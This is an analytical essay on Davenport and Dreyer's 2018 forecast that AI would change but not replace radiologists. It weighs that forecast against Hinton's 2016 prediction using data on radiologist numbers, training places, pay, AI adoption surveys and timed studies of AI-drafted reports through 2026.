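# Davenport and Dreyer's 2018 forecast that AI would change radiology but not replace radiologists

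## The prediction of 2016 and the reply of 2018

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to diagnose and treat disease. Technologists take the images, and radiologists, who are doctors, interpret them. The interpretation of an examination is called a reading. Some radiologists also use images to guide procedures. On 27 March 2018 *Harvard Business Review* published an essay by Thomas Davenport, who studies AI and work, and Keith Dreyer, a radiologist. They forecast that artificial intelligence would change radiologists' jobs but that most radiologists would keep them for decades. Several prominent people had forecast nearly the opposite, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 called for an end to training radiologists.

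### What deep learning had shown by 2018

Both sides were arguing about deep learning, a technique in which a computer adjusts the settings of a many-layered neural network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. After training on enough chest X-rays labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the network can estimate the probability of pneumonia in a new one. Research was growing fast. *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2017) covers more than 300 papers, most of them recent at the time. In *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Pesapane, Codari and Sardanelli (2018) report that publications on AI in radiology rose from 100–150 a year in 2007–2008 to 700–800 a year in 2016–2017.

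In November 2017 a Stanford group reported that a 121-layer neural network it had trained detected pneumonia better than radiologists did on average. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared the network with four Stanford radiologists on 420 chest X-rays, using the F1 score. This score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged images that show pneumonia and R is the share of pneumonia images that the reader flags. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084, only just excluded zero, and the best radiologist scored higher than the network, at 0.442.

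The test also had no independent record of which patients were ill. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader, human or machine, by agreement with the other four. All the scores were low, partly because radiologists often disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray. No reader saw a side view or the patient's history, which a hospital radiologist normally could. The result was real, but it covered only one finding in one kind of image. Andrew Ng, the group's senior member, nonetheless wondered publicly whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, according to *AI, radiology and the future of work*, a June 2018 leader in The Economist.

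### Hinton's forecast

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, spoke in 2016 at a conference in Toronto called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. His reason, as The New Republic quoted it, was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

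Hinton's prediction therefore had two time limits, five years and ten. Siegel and Schilling, in their September 2017 editorial *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*, cite a tweet of October 2016 with much the same message. Counted from that tweet, the limits fall in about October 2021 and October 2026. People who quote Hinton often leave out the second limit. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a British study that tested an AI system on radiologists' examination questions, gives five years as the only limit.

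The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his prescription. The prediction, that AI will perform the diagnostic task and no human will be needed for it, was within Hinton's expertise. The prescription, to stop training radiologists, seems to follow, but it depends on many facts about medicine and labour markets, where Hinton had no special knowledge. Gans found the argument compelling at the time, and recalls that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

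Hinton's words were narrower than Gans's version of the prediction. Even if a network can "do better" than radiologists at reading an image, hospitals can still need someone to decide what to do about the result. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

The prescription looked urgent because radiologists train for so long. A resident physician writing in The New Republic counts four years of medical school, a preliminary year, four years of radiology residency and one or two years of fellowship, for a total of ten or eleven years after college. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would have finished at about the end of Hinton's longer time limit, when, if he was right, machines would already do the work better than radiologists.

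*Prediction Machines*, which Gans later wrote with colleagues, shows where that inference can fail. The book lists five roles that would remain for people, at least in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when other information calls for it. It leaves open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

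### Other forecasts of replacement

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, dates the peak of the hype to 2016. His 2019 paper, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, lists three forecasts from that year besides Hinton's. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ziad Obermeyer and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists. Ng told *The Economist* that a highly trained radiologist might be in greater danger of being replaced by a machine than their own executive assistant. The third forecast appeared in October 2016 in *Harvard Business Review*, which published Davenport and Dreyer's essay about a year and a half later.

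These forecasts differ in strength. AI could displace "much of the work" while every radiologist kept their job, and Ng compared risks without giving a date. Elsewhere, in a passage that Siegel and Schilling quote, Emanuel did give a reason to expect rapid change. He argued that reading a scan is much easier than driving because nothing in the image moves, and that driverless cars had taken only ten years to go "from skepticism to reality".

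The *Harvard Business Review* article contradicts the later essay most directly. Richard Susskind and Daniel Susskind, two Oxford researchers, expected that "within decades" less-expert people, new kinds of experts and high-performing systems would replace most professionals, including doctors. They divided professional work into tasks and argued that many are routine and require no judgment or empathy. They added that a machine can outperform a professional without working the same way. Davenport and Dreyer also divided the job into tasks and looked ahead over a similar period, but they came to the opposite conclusion.

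### The essay and its authors

Davenport was a professor of management and information technology at Babson College. Dreyer was vice chairman of radiology and chief data science officer at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Physician viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, and also taught at Harvard Medical School. The same article quotes their central forecast that "the great majority of radiologists" would still have jobs "in the decades to come", and that AI would alter and enhance those jobs. This is usually called augmentation, meaning that AI takes over or assists with some tasks while a person keeps the job and the responsibility.

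Dreyer was also an officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute. The college, the professional body of US radiologists, founded the institute in 2017 to choose uses for AI in imaging, set standards and evaluate algorithms. Ridley (2017), in *ACR launches Data Science Institute to drive AI*, names Dreyer as its chief data scientist, and by that November he was its chief science officer. The essay presents the institute's work as part of the solution. Dreyer was therefore defending the prospects of his own profession while serving as an officer of the body that was to help bring AI into it. This doesn't make the essay's arguments wrong, but readers should take it into account.

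Dreyer also had high expectations of the technology. In November 2016 he lectured to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to the society's report, *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016), he accepted that machine intelligence might surpass that of all humans combined in about 2029. He also expected AI "soon" to help produce a precise report for every body part and examination. He said radiologists would be "centaur diagnosticians", borrowing "centaur" from the chess player Garry Kasparov, who used it for a human and a computer playing together.

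### The four arguments

The essay began by describing radiologists' work, which includes consulting with other physicians, relating images to medical records and test results, treating disease and talking to patients. If AI did take over reading images, which Davenport and Dreyer thought unlikely, most radiologists could turn to this other work, according to Ridley in *4 reasons why AI won't replace radiologists*. Reading was also a larger task than the headlines implied. Each AI tool did one narrow task, such as detecting nodules on a chest CT or bleeding on a brain MRI. Davenport and Dreyer wrote that a full reading would require thousands of these tasks, and AI could so far do only a few.

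The point about narrow tools is the stronger of these two. Langlotz notes that one catalogue of radiology diagnoses holds nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations, many of them for diseases that a radiologist seldom sees. The idea that radiologists could move to other work is weaker, because it depends on how much other work there is. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two observational studies and found that radiologists spent 66.7% of their time performing and interpreting examinations, 3.3% talking to the physicians who order them, and 0.2% talking to patients. The studies were small, one of 14 Canadian radiologists and the other of a single trainee. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, puts diagnosis at only about a third of radiologists' time. If the 66.7% figure is nearer the truth, current consultation work could not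 occupy most of the profession.

Davenport and Dreyer next argued that clinical processes were not ready for AI. Suppliers' tools answered different questions about the same thing. Among the lung-nodule detectors that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market, one might give the probability of a lesion, another the probability of cancer, and another the nodule's location. A hospital could not easily fit such a mixture into its daily routine. The Data Science Institute was defining common inputs, outputs and uses, which Davenport and Dreyer expected to take many years. Dreyer had made much the same case for the institute in Imaging Technology News (2017), warning that separate AI projects might address the wrong clinical questions and might not work with hospitals' various computer systems. This is a reason to expect only a delay, because the profession already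 knew how to solve such problems. The College had helped to create DICOM, a shared technical standard for medical imaging.

Davenport and Dreyer's argument about data was partly out of date when their essay appeared. They wrote that deep learning had succeeded elsewhere with millions of labelled images, while radiology had no aggregated repository of images, labelled or otherwise, and that vendors, hospitals, imaging facilities and patients each owned some. But Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, had already released 108,948 chest X-rays of 32,717 patients from the US National Institutes of Health. The Stanford group used an enlarged version of that collection for its pneumonia network.

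Still, the dataset from Wang and colleagues covered one kind of image from one institution, and its labels were not the definitive diagnoses Davenport and Dreyer had in mind. Software extracted the labels from the text of radiologists' reports. In a check against reports annotated by people, it found 93% of the pneumonia mentions, but about a third of its pneumonia labels were wrong, and it missed 60% of the masses. The obstacle was real for most of radiology, but less absolute than the essay suggested.

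Finally, Davenport and Dreyer asked whether the physician, the hospital, the vendor, or the data scientist who wrote the algorithm would be responsible if a machine missed a cancer. They also asked whether insurers would pay for AI as the only reader or as a second one beside a radiologist. They doubted that answers would come as fast as results from the laboratory, and thought AI might even have to become substantially better than radiologists before regulators and insurers changed their terms. Eliot Siegel, the radiologist who co-wrote the 2017 editorial, had guessed that even for a robot that already read as well as a radiologist, it could take 20 years to complete the data and testing for FDA clearance, the permission to sell a medical device in the United States.

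Payment has not always depended on proof of superiority. Langlotz recalls that US legislation gave extra payment for computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and that radiologists rushed to buy it. Later evidence showed no appreciable effect on their accuracy. But the software assisted a radiologist who remained responsible, so the "substantially better" condition may apply only to AI that replaces the radiologist.

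Three months later, The Economist made an argument about demand that is not among these four. If AI makes imaging cheaper, doctors may order more of it, and the work left for people may grow. Davenport and Kalakota (2019) expected AI to augment workers across health care as a whole, but named radiology and pathology as examples of the health jobs it was most likely to automate, because they deal with digital information.

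### The forecast as claims that can be checked

Hinton set two deadlines, about October 2021 and October 2026. Davenport and Dreyer set almost none, which makes their forecast harder to refute. It can be summarized as six claims.

1. Most radiologists keep their jobs "in the decades to come". This is the only claim about jobs with a time span. Two decades, the least that the plural allows, run to March 2038. The claim could fail before then, if most radiologists lost their jobs, but nobody can call it fulfilled yet.
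2. The jobs change. There is no date and no measure of how much, so almost any regular use of AI would satisfy it.
3. Each of the four obstacles slows AI: the breadth of the job and of a full reading, unready clinical processes, the lack of labelled images, and regulation, liability and insurance. Only the work on clinical processes has a term, "many years". Each obstacle is specific enough to check now.
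4. AI may have to be substantially better than radiologists before rules and payment change. The authors gave no date and no threshold. Evidence against it would be a regulator's approval of autonomous reporting, in which AI issues a result that no radiologist has read, on proof that the AI is merely as good.
5. Productivity gains may free radiologists' time for consulting with other physicians. With "may" and no date, this can hardly fail outright, although records of how radiologists spend their days can show whether it is happening.
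6. Radiologists who refuse to work with AI may find their jobs threatened. The authors took this from a blog post and attached no date or number to it. It is the vaguest of the six, and testing it would require data on what becomes of the radiologists who refuse.

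## Radiologists' jobs, training and pay since 2018

The first claim, that most radiologists would keep their jobs, has held so far. The number of radiologists has grown in the United States and the United Kingdom, and professional bodies in both countries say there are still too few. Estimates of the growth rate vary by source.

### Headcounts and pay

The number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research arm of the American College of Radiology (ACR). Ajay Malhotra and colleagues at Yale used other data and a longer period. They counted 34,328 practicing radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Both sources show growth, but the annual rates, about 1.8% and 0.9%, differ too much to combine the two into one series. The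 US population also grew, so by Malhotra's count the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

Both counts stop too early to show whether the forecasts of replacement changed who enters the profession. US medical graduates get their specialist training places through the yearly Match. Someone who matched in March 2019, the first Match after Davenport and Dreyer's essay, would have finished residency in 2024 and a one-year fellowship in 2025. The headcounts for 2022 and 2023 therefore include almost nobody who chose radiology after Hinton spoke, but they do show that hospitals were not cutting the radiologists they had. The only figure covering later years is less precise. The economist Christoph Herpfer put growth over the past decade at about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

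Pay has risen too. The same Fortune article cites a Medscape study that put the average US radiologist's salary at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. It also reports that the recruiting platform RadBoard counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. These figures would be consistent with employers competing for scarce staff, but some of the extra pay may be for extra work. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each radiologist reads more imaging studies every year while reimbursement falls.

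### Training places and applicants

Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, but US hospitals added training places. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported more places and fewer applicants, and records from the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the Match, confirm both. NRMP's *Advance Data Tables for the 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026) lists 1,515 radiology places of all kinds for 2026. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reported 1,451 the year before, which was then a record.

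Most of these places are in diagnostic radiology and begin after a preliminary year of general medicine. The table covers that group. Its earlier rows come from NRMP's *Results and Data 2020 Main Residency Match* (2020) and *Advance Data Tables 2023 Main Residency Match* (2023), and the applicant counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Radiology Business.

| Match | Places | Applicants | Applicants per place | Unfilled places |
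|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 990 | 1,480 | 1.5 | 23 |
| 2023 | 1,006 | 2,014 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,017 | 1,880 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2025 | 1,057 | 1,759 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2026 | 1,083 | 1,741 | 1.6 | 17 |

The number of radiology applicants fell by just under 14% from its 2023 peak to 2026. Active applicants in the Match as a whole rose 12% over that period, so a general shortage of applicants does not explain the drop. Still, 2023 was an unusual year, and the 2026 figure is about 18% higher than in 2020. Applicants can also rank several specialties, so the counts include people for whom radiology was a second choice.

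Figures from APDR, the association of US radiology program directors, go back to 2018. They are higher than those in the table because they are based on applications, which outnumber the final rankings. Diagnostic places of all types grew from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025. The association also gives the ratio of places to applicants, which implies roughly 2,000 applicants in 2018, 1,800 in 2020 and 2,350 in 2023. Before the 2026 Match, it warned that 35 to 40 diagnostic places might go unfilled, and 30 did.

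### Whether the forecasts deterred students

The direct testimony on whether the predictions deterred students from radiology is anecdotal and doesn't show how many turned away. The resident who wrote in The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of the predictions, and says that visiting medical students ask whether the residents expect to have jobs in ten years. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hype might discourage students and so worsen the shortage.

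Application counts include every applicant but do not record motives. Applications fell by about a tenth between 2018 and 2020, when talk of AI replacing radiologists was common, so the forecasts may have deterred some students. The subsequent rise of about 30% is hard to square with that explanation, unless students had stopped believing the forecasts as Hinton's five-year limit approached and passed.

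The radiologist Francis Deng, a former board member of the matching program, offered Radiology Business two guesses about why applications have fallen since 2023. One is that students remain unsure what AI will do to the specialty, and newer models that handle both text and images have made the question more prominent. The other is that Deng estimated only 67% of radiology applicants matched in 2023, which may have put off weaker candidates and those who wanted radiology as a backup. The rate had recovered to 81% by 2025, and Deng expected applicants to return once they noticed. Deng's method gives about 85% for 2026, yet total applications fell again. The largest group, final-year students at US MD-granting schools, rose from 1,038 to 1,050, but that change is too small to settle which guess is better.

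Even if the forecasts put some students off, they can't have done much to cause the shortage. The share of diagnostic places filled stayed between 96.9% and 100% from 2019 to 2024, according to Radiology Business, and was about 98% in 2026. The number of training places limits the number of new radiologists, and each year several hundred more people want a place than can have one. The limit is tighter in the United Kingdom, where the ratio of applicants to first-year training posts rose from about 4 to 1 in 2013 to 11 to 1 in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026.

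### Why demand outran supply

Malhotra and colleagues found that US radiology training places rose 66% between 2002 and 2025, while places across all specialties rose 89%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

Meanwhile, the share of radiologists who stop practicing each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to a Neiman study summarized by ACR. In a workforce of about 37,500, those rates would mean roughly 410 and 940 departures a year, compared with about 1,450 training places in 2025. Most of the rise came before the pandemic, as the rate had already reached 2.0% by 2019. Subspecialists were 37% more likely to leave than generalists, and women 26% more likely than men. ACR suggests that burnout may be a cause. The figures do not show whether fear of AI played any part.

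US radiology caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to a figure that Quiroz-Gutierrez takes from the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. The cause people usually name first is aging, since older patients need more scans. Doctors are also ordering more scans per patient, a trend that is clearest in the British data. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that CT scans ordered from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while emergency attendances per 100,000 people stayed level. The college attributes the general rise in imaging partly to new screening programs, clinical guidelines that call for more scans, and doctors becoming less willing to take risks.

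The mix of work has also become harder. Complex examinations, such as CT and MRI, have risen from 22% of all UK scans in 2019 to 28% now, and a complex CT can take far longer to read than a plain X-ray. The college also thinks that many scans don't benefit the patient. If so, hospitals could reduce some of the unmet demand without new technology.

Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that AI has increased demand by making scans cheaper and faster to produce, an effect The Economist anticipated in 2018. This is plausible, but Quiroz-Gutierrez gives no figures that would separate AI's effect from the other causes.

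### The British shortfall

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK was short of 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists in 2025, or 32% of the number it considers necessary for safe and effective care. The shortfall was 29% in 2024, although the college has refined its method over time. It forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030 if trends continue. The count of radiologists in post is solid because every UK radiology department answered the census, but the shortfall also depends on the college's judgment of how many are needed.

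In the college's headline comparison, demand for complex scans rose 9% in a year while the UK consultant workforce grew 4.3%, but the scan figure covers only England. Over five years the gap is narrower, with demand growing 5.9% a year and the workforce 3.9%.

Some radiologists can be looking for work even when the college reports a shortfall, because the shortfall is not a count of vacancies. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze at some point, twice the share of the year before. One radiologist who passed the final specialist examinations in March 2025 did not find a post until December, because hospitals kept withdrawing the money for jobs. Hospitals still bought radiologists' labor on a large scale, even where they would not create posts. The National Health Service spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourced reading, extra sessions and temporary staff, enough by the college's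 estimate to pay more than 3,000 consultants.

The college has an interest in reporting a large shortfall, since it uses the figure to argue for more training places and an end to hiring freezes. ACR has a similar interest, and its own institute studies the US workforce. The US Health Resources and Services Administration, which is outside the profession, projected in December 2025 that the supply of radiologists would meet 90% of demand in 2038, according to ACR. That is still a shortage, but much smaller than the British one. The agency projected 88% for all physicians, so it expects a slightly smaller shortage in radiology than in medicine as a whole.

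The shortage is evidence that AI has not reduced the total demand for radiologists. Many commentators go further and take it as proof that Hinton was wrong about the technology, but demand can grow even if AI reduces the time a radiologist spends on each scan, as long as the number of scans doctors order rises faster than the time per scan falls. In the UK, the number of complex scans per consultant has been growing by about 2% a year. AI, outsourcing or longer hours could explain some of that growth, although only one in five departments told the census that AI had reduced its workload.

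Payment rules also sustain demand for radiologists, regardless of what the software can do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital with a flawless algorithm would still need a radiologist to get paid by these programs. Employment figures therefore don't measure how well AI reads scans, which requires testing the AI directly.

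### Projections to 2055

The Neiman Institute has tried to estimate how long the US shortage will last, with one study of supply and another of demand. In *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025) started from the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. They used ten years of enrollment files to estimate how likely radiologists are to leave after a given number of years in practice, allowing for differences between men and women and between the periods before and after Covid-19. They then added new radiologists each year, based on the trend in Match places since 2005. The projected workforce in 2055 is 47,119 if the number of places stays at its 2024 level, a rise of 25.7%, and 52,591 if it keeps growing, a rise of 40.3%. Switching between pre-pandemic and post-pandemic attrition rates changes the 2055 projection by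 3,116 radiologists.

Christensen, Drake and colleagues (2025) estimated future demand for scans in *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*. They used insurance claims from 2018 to 2022 to calculate how many scans people of each age, sex and type of insurance receive, then applied those rates to the Census Bureau's population projections. If the rates stay the same, use in 2055 will be 16.9% to 26.9% higher than in 2023, depending on the type of scan. Population growth accounts for 73% to 88% of the increase and aging for only 12% to 27%. If recent trends in scans per person instead continue until 2030, the projected change by 2055 ranges from a 5.6% fall to a 45.2% rise.

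The ACR concludes that the radiologist shortage will neither worsen nor improve unless somebody acts. It assumes that training places stop growing and that attrition stays at its higher, post-pandemic level. Under those assumptions, the workforce grows 20.9%, about as much as the number of scans. The assumption about training places is already out of date, since the 2026 Match offered 10% more radiology places than the 2024 Match. If places keep growing, supply would outpace demand in the study's main scenario and the shortage would shrink.

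Several radiologists doubted the projections, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. Ned Holman, who practices in Alaska, said nobody knows what technologies or laws will come, and urged caution about adding training places. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Texas, called 30-year projections "a fool's errand" and noted that clinicians who are not radiologists already read a growing share of images. Eric Christensen, the lead author of both studies, called the criticisms fair and agreed that AI's effect is unknown. He said the purpose was to show how much attrition, training places and scan use matter.

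That is a reasonable defense of the method, but it leaves out changes in productivity, the variable on which Hinton disagreed with Davenport and Dreyer. Even small changes would outweigh the projected gap. If the average radiologist read 1% more scans each year, the annual number per radiologist would be about 37% higher by 2055, more than the entire projected rise in scans at today's rates of use.

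## AI tools in radiologists' work, 2018 to 2026

Davenport and Dreyer expected AI to change radiologists' jobs and thought it might free some of their time. AI has changed the job in the weak sense that AI tools are now common in radiology departments. There is much less support for the idea that it frees time. Most radiologists who use AI say it has not reduced their workload, and the best evidence of time saved comes from recent tools that draft reports.

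### The spread of AI since 2018

Codari, Melazzini and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology (ESR) in late 2018, about eight months after the essay appeared. A fifth of respondents already used AI in their practice. Among all respondents, 256 expected AI to reduce the work of reporting and 248 expected it to increase that work.

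Dreyer co-wrote the next large survey, which the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute ran in spring 2020. The institute estimated that about 30% of radiologists used AI. The exact share is uncertain. Ridley, in *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?*, reports that 493 of 1,861 respondents, or 33.5%, used AI, but 493 is 26.5% of 1,861. The higher figure would be right if about 1,470 people answered that question. Some respondents may also have counted the older computer-aided detection software for mammograms as AI.

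Dreyer said in 2016 that AI would "soon" help to report every kind of examination, but in 2020 most radiologists were not using it. About 72% of the non-users had no plans to buy AI, and 80% saw no benefit in it. Among users, 94% said it performed inconsistently, though most were satisfied with it overall.

The ESR repeated its survey in different forms. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) found that 40% of respondents had used AI in clinical practice. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) found that 48% were using it. Fewer than 3% of members answered each of the three surveys, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The 2024 sample also included many more people who were not radiologists. The upward trend is believable, but actual use was probably lower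 than reported.

In the British census, which covers every radiology department, the share of departments using AI rose from 69% in 2024 to 75% in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. A department counts as a user even if it has only one tool for one kind of scan, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many radiologists use AI or how often. The College also reports that all hospitals in Northern Ireland use AI for something, compared with only 38% of Scottish health boards.

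The Pew Charitable Trusts' *AI Landscape Analysis* (2022) found that 32% of US hospitals used AI to interpret images. The newest American survey covers only breast imaging, which had long used such software. About 47% of its respondents had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Response rate | Using AI |
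|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codari and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2018 | 675 ESR members | 2.8% | 20% |
| American College of Radiology, in Ridley | Apr–May 2020 | 1,861 people | Not given | About 30% |
| Becker and colleagues | Jan–Mar 2022 | 690 radiologists | 2.5% | 40% |
| Pew Charitable Trusts | Sept 2022 | US hospitals, mostly through their chief medical officers | Not given | 32%, to interpret images |
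| Zanardo and colleagues | Jan–Mar 2024 | 572 ESR members, 61% of them radiologists | 2.0% | 48% |
| Royal College of Radiologists | 2024 | UK departments | 100% | 69% |
| Royal College of Radiologists | 2025 | UK departments | 100% | 75% |
| AuntMinnie | Published Aug 2026 | 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging | Not given | 47%, to detect breast cancer |

The number of AI products has grown much faster than their use. The FDA had authorized about 90 AI devices for all of medicine by the end of 2017, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), which compiles yearly figures from the agency's list. By September 2026 it had authorized 1,614, including 1,230 for radiology. The list held about 640 devices by the end of 2022, but 64% of the hospitals in Pew's September 2022 survey had no FDA-cleared AI imaging tool in use.

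### Detecting, prioritizing and drafting

A detection tool analyzes a scan and marks what looks abnormal, such as a nodule or a fracture. It can save time by shortening the radiologist's search, but the radiologist still reads the whole scan and must also judge each mark. Langlotz told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that "in some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down" because somebody has to work out which detections are false. One British radiologist reported in the census that AI slows down stroke reporting because the radiologist checks its result, often concludes that it is wrong, and then has to explain this in the report.

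Radiologists would save more time if they didn't check the software's results, but they would let its mistakes through. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing incorrect AI predictions. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software and talking to those who agree too often, such as a radiologist who accepts 99% of the results from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

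Prioritizing tools, also called triage tools, check the scans waiting for a radiologist and move suspected emergencies to the front of the queue. Patients with urgent conditions get a diagnosis sooner, but the radiologist has just as many scans to read.

AI software could alert treating teams to urgent findings much sooner. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) ran software on 97,651 X-rays at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, to look for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The software flagged 78 X-rays, 56 of which showed a pneumothorax. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the researchers' definition of urgent. It flagged X-rays a median of 24 seconds after the scan, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the treating team.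 Nobody saw the flags during the test, so the researchers could not measure whether they would have helped patients.

In draft reporting, AI writes a preliminary report that a radiologist checks, edits and signs. This is the only one of the three that takes over something radiologists must do for every scan. The time it saves depends on how much of the draft they have to correct. Related software, such as Rad AI's Impressions, turns the findings a radiologist has dictated into the report's concluding summary, without interpreting the image itself. Imaging Technology News quotes the vendor's claim that this saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

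### What users say about their workload

In the survey by Becker and colleagues, 185 radiologists had used AI for diagnosis. Of these, 69.8% said it had not reduced the workload, 22.7% said it had, and the rest did not answer. Among 111 users of prioritization tools, 23.4% found them very helpful for reducing workload and 62.2% found them moderately helpful. Only the question about prioritization had a middle answer, so the two results are hard to compare.

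The 2025 British census covered each use separately. The last three columns of the table give percentages of the departments that use AI for that purpose.

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Less work | No change | More work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Prioritizing images | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

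Using AI in image acquisition probably adds to radiologists' work because faster scanners produce more scans to read. Report drafting has the best result, and the Royal College of Radiologists cites it in urging more investment in AI for administrative tasks. But that result comes from very few departments. Judging by the census figures for England, the UK has roughly 160 departments, so fewer than 20 draft reports with AI and only about four of those say it has reduced their work.

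Of the departments that introduced AI in 2025, 28% told the college that it had raised productivity, 61% saw no effect and 11% said productivity had fallen. By comparison, 70% of departments reported a gain after hiring administrative help or moving tasks between staff. Some AI tools had been in use for only a few months at the time of the census, so part of their benefit may still be to come.

Breast radiologists show a similar gap between what non-users expect from AI and what users report. AuntMinnie reports that 59.3% of non-users expected AI to reduce the number of women called back for more tests, while 34.7% of users had seen a reduction. For burnout, 56.0% of non-users expected an improvement and 29.4% of users reported one.

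Expectations that AI will reduce the reporting workload have fallen in Europe too. The share of all ESR survey respondents who expected a reduction fell from 38% in 2018 to 32% in 2024, while the share who expected an increase rose from 37% to 47%.

A Swiss network of 20 imaging centers reports better results. In 2025, Antonopoulos reported in the RSNA's *Daily Bulletin* that 91% of the network's radiologists had used AI and that turnaround times had fallen by 16% for knee MRI and 33% for X-rays of injuries. The network's own head of research presented these figures. Turnaround includes the time a scan waits, so a report can arrive sooner even if the radiologist spends just as long on it.

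### Timed studies of radiologists with and without AI

An early experiment suggested that accurate AI predictions would not be enough to improve radiologists' diagnoses. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so, and radiologists took longer when they had predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless these errors could be corrected, it was usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to AI than to have them work together. However,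 the AI in this experiment supplied only probabilities and left the radiologist to write the report.

Northwestern tested AI-drafted reports in everyday care between November 2023 and April 2024. Its model drafted a report for every plain X-ray, of any part of the body, within seconds. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model. The average time to document an X-ray fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. A comparison group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts and found no difference in accuracy.

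This is the strongest evidence that AI can make radiologists more productive, but it doesn't come from a randomized trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the draft and may have used it more for X-rays where it was likely to help. The estimated average saving of 29 seconds is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 22 seconds. The drafts needed a lot of editing. The changes came to 31% of the draft's word count in the median chest report and 63% in the median report for other parts of the body.

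If radiologists spend two-thirds of their time performing and interpreting examinations, as Langlotz's average suggests, a 15.5% saving on all of that work would free roughly a tenth of their working day. That would be valuable in a country as short of radiologists as the UK, but it is far from enough to replace most of them. The estimate assumes that the gain for plain X-rays would carry over to CT and MRI, and to image-guided procedures, where there may be no draft to write.

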